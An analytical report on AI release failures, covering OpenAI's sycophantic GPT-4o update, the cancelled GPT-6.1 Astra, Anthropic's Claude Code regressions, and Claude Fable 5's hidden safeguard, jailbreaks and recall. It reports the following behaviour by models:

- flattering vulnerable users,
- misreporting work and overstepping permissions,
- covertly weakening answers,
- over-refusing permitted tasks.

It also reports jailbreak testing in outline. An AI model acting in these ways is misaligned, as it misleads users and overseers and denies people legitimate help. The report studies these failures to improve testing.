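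Courts may not accept average accuracy as a defense either. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). By October, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech (Forrester, 2026, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*).

Google can also avoid many errors with little loss to users, who still get the ordinary results if it leaves out an overview. It therefore makes sense to require much more accuracy for a question about a drug dose than for one about a museum, and to show no overview when there is little source material to support one. Agnoli and colleagues recommend switching overviews off for health questions that are too complex or risky. Switching them off for all health questions would also remove the emergency advice that the overviews usually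 got right.

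## OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them against their own interest, and they complained at once. As a joke, one user pitched ChatGPT a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and it answered that the plan "has potential". This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

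Other answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

### How training produced the flattery

To make a chatbot, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of data and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and several *reward signals* score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. This training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

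The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to user feedback, memory and how recent the data was. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20 percent of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the ratings' share would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

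OpenAI's staff gave different explanations. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a faulty system message, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot. Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Both may be right, but as of July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes, according to Georgetown Law.

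### What the four kinds of check showed

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They released one known internally as HH.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced model designers | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
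| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as health and suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

OpenAI could have built the missing launch test for sycophancy in time. It had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety evaluations were poorly suited to finding the problem because it can arise with users who aren't malicious, such as someone who wants approval for stopping their medication.

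The A/B test had a subtler weakness, because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings after training it partly on them. A good result could show that the training had made the model more popular without showing that popularity was the right aim.

OpenAI and its employees gave different accounts of the expert testing. According to OpenAI, testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had a reason to remember the warning as vague, since a specific warning is harder to dismiss. That three people described the same channel is fairly good evidence that the warning was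 more specific than the company suggested.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI had to decide whether some testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It later wrote that it released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

OpenAI did not name the person who decided to release the update. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw it. By then, how often people returned to the chatbot had become an important measure for the company. Georgetown Law's open questions include what the approval process was, who was accountable and what score was required for release.

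The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system message to reduce the flattery, and on Monday, April 28, it started the rollback.

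Two days was too short for a useful staged rollout. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and all of them could get the update before the company had understood the first complaints. Those complaints came from the most vocal users, so they don't show that most users disliked the update. Someone may enjoy a compliment during an A/B test but realize that it means nothing after seeing twenty screenshots of the same compliment.

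The rollback didn't completely remove the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The April update probably accounts for few of these cases, because it was in use for only about four days and Altman had received puzzling emails from captivated users in March, before its release. The cases don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, but they suggest that the milder sycophancy of other versions deserved as much attention as the update that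 people mocked online.

### What OpenAI promised

In its post-mortem of May 2, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests
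- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch
- measure better how closely its models follow its published guidelines
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise would have changed the decision on HH. It is also the hardest to check, because a company can hold a model back without announcing it.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes the model's safety tests, shows that the company had kept its promise to measure sycophancy. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

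OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training, which creates a risk that the model learns to avoid only the flattery the grader recognizes. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, makes this objection but accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term. Some outside evidence supports OpenAI. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

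GPT-5 also launched with known faults. Its fast model was worse than GPT-4o at putting the company's instructions above those of developers and users. It also did significantly worse on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content to be of low severity. OpenAI said it would work on all these problems after the launch. It had promised only to consider behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, so releasing GPT-5 with these faults didn't break the promise. But OpenAI gave no threshold that would explain why they were acceptable.

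The loudest complaints were about OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, a problem that no test of GPT-5 could have caught. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in a livestream and published its test results, but it had not warned users about the removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days of the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. He also called the sudden removal a mistake.

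OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because users wanted it, which was a reasonable response to people who relied on it. But by OpenAI's own measure, the model was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement.

In October 2025, the company updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, but a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about one such message. A small A/B test could easily miss a fault that affects only these conversations.

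The same month, Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The measure that had favored HH still mattered, though this doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standards.

Later system cards are more open about errors. In September 2026, almost three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected the health scores in the model's card because it had set up the original evaluations wrongly, and recorded the correction in a public log. Whether ChatGPT still flatters people is disputed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find it as bad as ever, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. This is too little evidence to settle the question.

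### The release that OpenAI canceled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. This is the best evidence that behavior problems can now block a launch. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also pressed on without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

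Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) reports her view that a model that asks permission too often is lazy and gives up at obstacles, while one that is too persistent oversteps.

OpenAI had promised to take deception seriously as a reason to hold a model, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Astra had performed poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behavior matches what people want, so the test results agreed with the researchers' concerns. With HH, the metrics were good and only the testers were uneasy. OpenAI is not publicly known to have held a model under those conditions, though it might have done so without announcing it.

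It was also easier to win support for caution in 2026. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, amid a wider push to slow the technology down. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

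### When a hunch should hold a launch

A tester may dislike a new model only because it is unfamiliar, and people who have spent years shaping a chatbot's tone notice changes that most users don't care about. If OpenAI held back every update that felt off to someone, it would block many good releases, including some that fix known faults.

A company can decide how much weight to give its testers by checking how often they have been right. Suppose it looks back at 100 updates, ten of which turned out to have a serious behavior fault (the numbers are invented):

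| | Faulty updates | Sound updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers raised a concern | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Testers raised no concern | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

These testers are wrong in 18 of the 25 cases where they raise a concern, but a concern still raises the chance of a serious fault from 10 to 28 percent. Holding all 25 updates would stop seven faulty ones and delay 18 sound ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as delaying a sound one (18 ÷ 7). A week's delay does little harm when the update is a change of personality that reaches 500 million people, but it may do too much when the update is an urgent security fix.

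The company can block fewer good releases if it responds to a concern with a short delay and a targeted test. If testers say a model flatters users, staff can write several hundred prompts in which users propose bad ideas, and compare the answers with those of the current model. Suppose this test catches six of the seven faulty updates and wrongly fails two of the 18 sound ones. The company then holds back eight updates, six of which are faulty, and releases the other 17 a few days late. It still releases four faulty updates, the one that the test missed and the three that no tester noticed.

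A good A/B result shouldn't override a concern about flattery, because a flattering model is at least as likely to win the test as a sound one. A win therefore leaves the chance of a fault at 28 percent or higher. OpenAI was wrong to rely on users' ratings to decide whether the model was flattering them, since the ratings couldn't show that. This would have been a mistake even if OpenAI's testers were usually wrong.

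To fill in such a table with real numbers, a company would need its testers to write down their concerns before they see the metrics. Five major updates in about a year are too few for a reliable estimate. OpenAI could get more data by giving new testers an unlabeled mix of old versions, including HH, and counting how often they identify the faulty ones.

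## Anthropic's Claude Code changes and Claude Fable 5 launch, 2026

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse by changing a default setting, a memory feature and a line of instructions. Unlike OpenAI's flattering update, these changes did not involve retraining a model. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems users reported. In June it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for the general public. Within three days, it had apologized for one of the model's safeguards and, after outsiders got past another, withdrawn the model on government orders.

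### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude reasons in writing before it answers. Users of Claude Code can choose how much it reasons, and more reasoning generally gives better but slower results. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because, on high, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks. When users complained, the company made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

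The memory feature was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. It also stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cache expires if the session sits idle. On March 26, Anthropic began dropping old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour, since it would have to reprocess those sessions anyway.

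The program should have deleted Claude's record of its earlier reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it did so again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 but did not publish a measurement of how much the quality of Claude's work had suffered.

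On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, and added a line to Claude Code's system message to make its output shorter. The line limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no harm. It later removed lines from the system message one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on April 20.

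### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints

Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a vague, general decline. In late March, for example, someone who worked in short sessions got only the reduced reasoning, while someone who returned to a session after a long break also got the forgetfulness.

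Many employees were using a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, not the one customers had. An experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the memory bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Even without these obstacles, a tester who opens a new session, runs a task and closes it will never see the bug. Finding the cause took more than a week.

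Anthropic's internal tests had shown a small loss from the reduced reasoning, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. InfoQ (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it reports that internal tests and staff use caught none of the three problems.

The tests did not detect the drop caused by the brief-answers instruction, and a drop of that size is hard to measure. Suppose a model passes 70 percent of tasks before a change and 67 percent after it. If each version ran a separate sample of tasks, a company would need about 3,700 tasks per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce that number.

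InfoQ describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it to editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic has not confirmed every claim, but the symptoms she reported match the company's account well. A company can count a tool's actions without test questions, so it can do this on real sessions, including the resumed ones that its testers seldom open.

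Besides the soak periods and gradual rollouts, Anthropic promised to:

- have more of its staff use the exact public version
- run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system message, and keep checking the effect of individual lines
- make those changes easier to review and audit
- apply instructions written for one model only to that model
- let its automated code reviewer see more of the related code.

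The last promise came from an experiment in which both models were given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.7 found the memory bug but Opus 4.6 did not. However, this was one bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company did not say how many false alarms the reviewer raises. Using the public version more might not have exposed the bug either, since the display change hid it there too. A gradual rollout that compared resumed sessions with and without the new feature would have been more likely to expose it.

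### Prompts and settings as releases

None of the three changes altered a model, and developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A company that uses its full release process only for new models will miss changes like these.

Such changes can affect safety as well as quality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 compares the model's answers to harmful requests with and without a near-final version of the Claude app's system message. The message raised the share of harmless responses from 96.94 to 98.51 percent, roughly halving the failures, but it also raised refusals of acceptable requests from 0.01 to 0.49 percent. Anthropic relied on the same message to correct most of a decline in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm. Shortening the message later could bring those problems back without any change to the model. Anthropic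 acknowledges that it updates these instructions on a different schedule from its models, and that its results describe only early June.

Safeguard settings matter in the same way. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had cut these transfers by about 85 percent. Users could now get Fable 5's answers to many more biology questions, so in terms of risk, the change was a release. Anthropic treated it at least partly as one by consulting experts and checking that the new filter still generally caught harmful questions and research that could be misused.

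A company can require a full set of tests for any change to what the model reads, how long it reasons or which requests it may answer, even though it can't run every test for each small change, such as correcting a typo in a menu.

### The safeguard that users could not see

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed less than three months later. On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to trusted partners, mainly for defending software. It released Fable 5 to everyone with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. If a classifier detected a request about cyberattacks or sensitive biology,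 the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

Fable 5 still answered requests about building frontier AI models, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful and did not tell the user. It did not want to speed up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original passage from the 319-page system card.

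Researchers noticed the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a work tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype labs use to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research, so the technology would advance anyway and the company would gain power over everyone else.

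Howard's objection applies to any restriction on rivals, hidden or not. The secrecy caused a separate harm, which the small share of traffic affected doesn't excuse. A developer who got a poor answer about training infrastructure couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was bad at the subject, Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose, or a classifier had mistaken an innocent request for a forbidden one. A notice would have let the developer switch to another model.

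Anthropic apologized on June 10 and said it would make the safeguard visible. Its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust would have taken longer. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with few false alarms. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and Anthropic revised the system card on June 11.

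*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic may stop rivals from using its model to build their own but calls the concealment a serious mistake, which seems right. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Visible safeguards also cause problems. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The notice of the switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a program that reads only the answers would miss it.

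### Testing before the release

The government's order concerned the cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic had tested much more heavily. A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A narrow one unlocks a particular behavior, while a *universal* one unlocks most or all of the behaviors the safeguards should block. To test for both, Anthropic wrote attack tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed at one, the safeguards were probably the reason.

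| Who attacked | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Exploited a browser vulnerability and completed some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
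| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Fable 5's final safeguards | Jailbreak for single questions within hours; some longer tasks partly completed after about two more days |

The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests because participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or go back a step after being blocked, and real attackers can do both. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and none worked, but the UK institute's testers developed a new one within hours. Testing a model against known attacks therefore gives little evidence of how well it will resist new ones.

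The UK institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It warned that its results were interim and that the time it had needed did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models. In its launch post, Anthropic disclosed the institute's progress toward a universal jailbreak but called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The US government also took part in the testing. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

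### The order of June 12

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else.

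It isn't clear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* relays a report that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

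Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says hours of talks failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, and received no further details.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

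Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, Dawn reports. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Just Security pointed out soon afterward that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Export-control experts also doubted that the law covers models that people use remotely.

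### What Anthropic disputed

In its statement that evening, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but did not deny that it worked. It described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known, and wrote that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that if regulators recalled models for findings like this one, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

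In a later, more detailed account of its comparison, Anthropic said that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said that all eight other models it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

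If the comparison is right, an attacker could have done everything in Amazon's report with a model that nobody had recalled. However, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers produced. The worry was that someone could use the same jailbreak for harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak unlocked one borderline behavior and none of the model's special abilities, but its account doesn't describe trying the jailbreak on those harder tasks. Independent testers could settle the question by trying it on them.

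Anthropic also called the unlocked behavior routine defensive work. That description fits the search for vulnerabilities better than it fits the exploit. A list Anthropic published after the model's return includes exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block.

The UK institute had already shown that the safeguards could fail, and Anthropic had disclosed this. Amazon then found a specific gap in them that the earlier testing had missed.

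### How access returned

On June 26, Lutnick allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes his letter, in which he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing an evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

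Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to require a license again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

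Neither side published a threshold that the safeguards had to meet. Four members of Congress from both parties had asked for the criteria on June 18 in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether other available models had the same capability, and whether the government had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

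### Was the safeguard weak?

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were stronger than those of earlier models. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded about a tenth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the recall and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

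Anthropic's classifiers did not keep out every skilled attacker. The company had expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but the UK institute got answers to single questions within hours. Its testers could not reliably complete long attacks, which would do more damage, so the result doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's expectation. Anthropic knew narrow jailbreaks were possible and accepted that limitation when it released the model.

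### Was the recall proportionate?

The government had a reason to act fast. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and a large cloud company had now reported a way around those safeguards. On June 12, officials could not be sure how far the jailbreak went. A pause of a few days would have done little harm compared with a wave of serious cyberattacks. The administration also said that Anthropic had failed to take the concerns seriously.

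But the order went further than this reasoning supports. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given to trusted partners with fewer cybersecurity safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards hardly changed the risk from Mythos 5. The order took Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to protect important software. Officials could have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique and threatened a recall if the company failed to do so.

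Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. The government may have unpublished evidence. On the public evidence, a short pause was defensible, but keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks was not.

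### Should the gate have caught it?

No release test could have found every narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic might never have released Fable 5 if it had waited until testers found none. It could have waited for the UK institute to finish, which would have shown whether the partial jailbreak could become universal. Anthropic has not said what result from the institute would have stopped the launch.

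Since Anthropic expected jailbreaks, it could also have agreed in advance with the government on how to judge them. It drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners only after the recall. The first criterion is how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, and one that adds nothing gets the lowest rating. Amazon's finding would probably get that rating if Anthropic's comparison is right. Anthropic had already defended itself on the same grounds when it wrote the draft, so the rating wouldn't independently support its case. But if Anthropic and the government had agreed on a scale before June 9, they could have spent June 12 checking what the jailbreak added.

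Anthropic did not need attackers to find the problem with the hidden safeguard, because the safeguard worked as intended and the company had described it in its own system card. A reviewer with the power to hold the release could have objected to deliberately weakening customers' answers without telling them. Anthropic could also have shown the system card paragraph to a few outside researchers before the launch, since researchers objected within hours of reading it.

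## Why internal tests missed the failures

Most of the companies in these cases tested their products before release, some of them heavily. Their tests missed the failures for six reasons, and some cases involved more than one.

| Why testing didn't prevent the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested the condition that caused it | Meta's Live AI, which the team rehearsed with few glasses in the building; AI Overviews, on questions almost nobody had asked; Claude Code's memory bug, in sessions left idle for an hour |
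| Testers used a different version | Claude Code, since many employees ran an internal build |
| Nobody measured the property | The GPT-4o update, which had no launch test for sycophancy |
| There were too few trials | Meta's video call, after about a hundred test calls; Claude Code's brief-answers instruction, after a narrow set of tests |
| The company tested changes singly but shipped them together | The GPT-4o update |
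| The company knew the weakness and accepted it | Uber's test car; Claude Code's lower reasoning setting; Claude Fable 5's narrow jailbreaks and hidden safeguard |

Some cases don't fit in the table. Tesla hasn't described the tests behind its decisions, and nobody outside the companies has confirmed why the humanoids fell. Google could have caught Bard's telescope error just by having someone look up the fact.

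People at Uber already knew about the disabled emergency braking, the safety drivers' phone use and the objections to one-person crews, so the company would have learned little from more testing. It may have missed one fault, the software's loss of tracking data, which regular track tests with dummies crossing the road might have exposed.

More testing can find unknown faults, but once a fault is known, only someone with the power to hold the release can do anything about it. The GPT-4o update falls between these two cases, since some testers were uneasy about the model and OpenAI released it anyway.

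That update also shows how two reasons for missing a failure can combine. A company that makes five changes can test each one alone, but it also needs to test the combination it plans to release. It doesn't need to test all 26 ways to combine two or more of them. OpenAI tested the finished update but didn't check it for flattery.

### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails at an unknown rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent, since any higher rate would make that result even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

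A robot that falls in 5 percent of its runs has a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 rehearsals without a fall (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Its makers could then easily conclude that it is ready, but it would still have a 40 percent chance of falling at least once in ten shows. At 95 percent confidence, 20 clean rehearsals rule out only fall rates above about 14 percent. The team would need 59 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent.

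Meta could also have missed a rare fault in its hundred test calls. If the fault affected one call in a hundred, the team would have had a 37 percent chance of never seeing it.

People use chatbots so often that even a very low failure rate matters. If a model answers 10,000 test prompts without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03 percent. In 100 million messages, that rate would produce 30,000 failures. The true number might be 300 or zero, and the test can't show which. To lower the bound to 30 failures, the model would have to answer 10 million test prompts without a failure.

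It would also need a reliable way to spot failures. If the person or program checking the answers catches only 80 percent of the failures, the bound rises by a quarter, to 37,500 failures in 100 million messages.

### When the trials are alike, or unlike real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each trial is an independent sample of real use. Test prompts often aren't independent. A tester may write 100 questions and have a program reword each one 100 times. If a model handles every version of a question the same way, the 10,000 prompts amount to 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

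The versions are usually only somewhat alike. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of versions per question and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 versions and a *ρ* of just 0.1, 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 920 independent ones. The bound is then about 0.33 percent, eleven times higher than if all 10,000 were independent.

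Repeating a test until it goes well also makes the result misleading. If a team holds three series of 20 rehearsals with the robot that falls 5 percent of the time, at least one series has a 74 percent chance of being clean. A team that remembers only that series will overestimate the robot's reliability. Results are also misleading when engineers fix each failure and rerun the same prompts until all of them pass, because the prompts then measure how well the engineers fixed those particular answers.

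Tests that don't reflect real use can be even more misleading. Suppose 1 percent of real messages come late in very long conversations, and the test prompts include none of these. Then 10,000 clean results put no upper limit on the failure rate in that 1 percent, and adding more short prompts would not change that. If a tenth of those messages failed, there would be 100,000 failures in 100 million messages, more than three times the supposed maximum.

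A model that fails 5 percent of deliberately difficult prompts may fail far less often with ordinary users. These prompts help testers find weaknesses, but the failure rate doesn't predict how often people will encounter them. It also doesn't predict how often determined attackers will succeed, because they keep trying until they find a prompt that works, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers did with Fable 5.

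### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that gets typical prompts by reusing real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the steps. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply.

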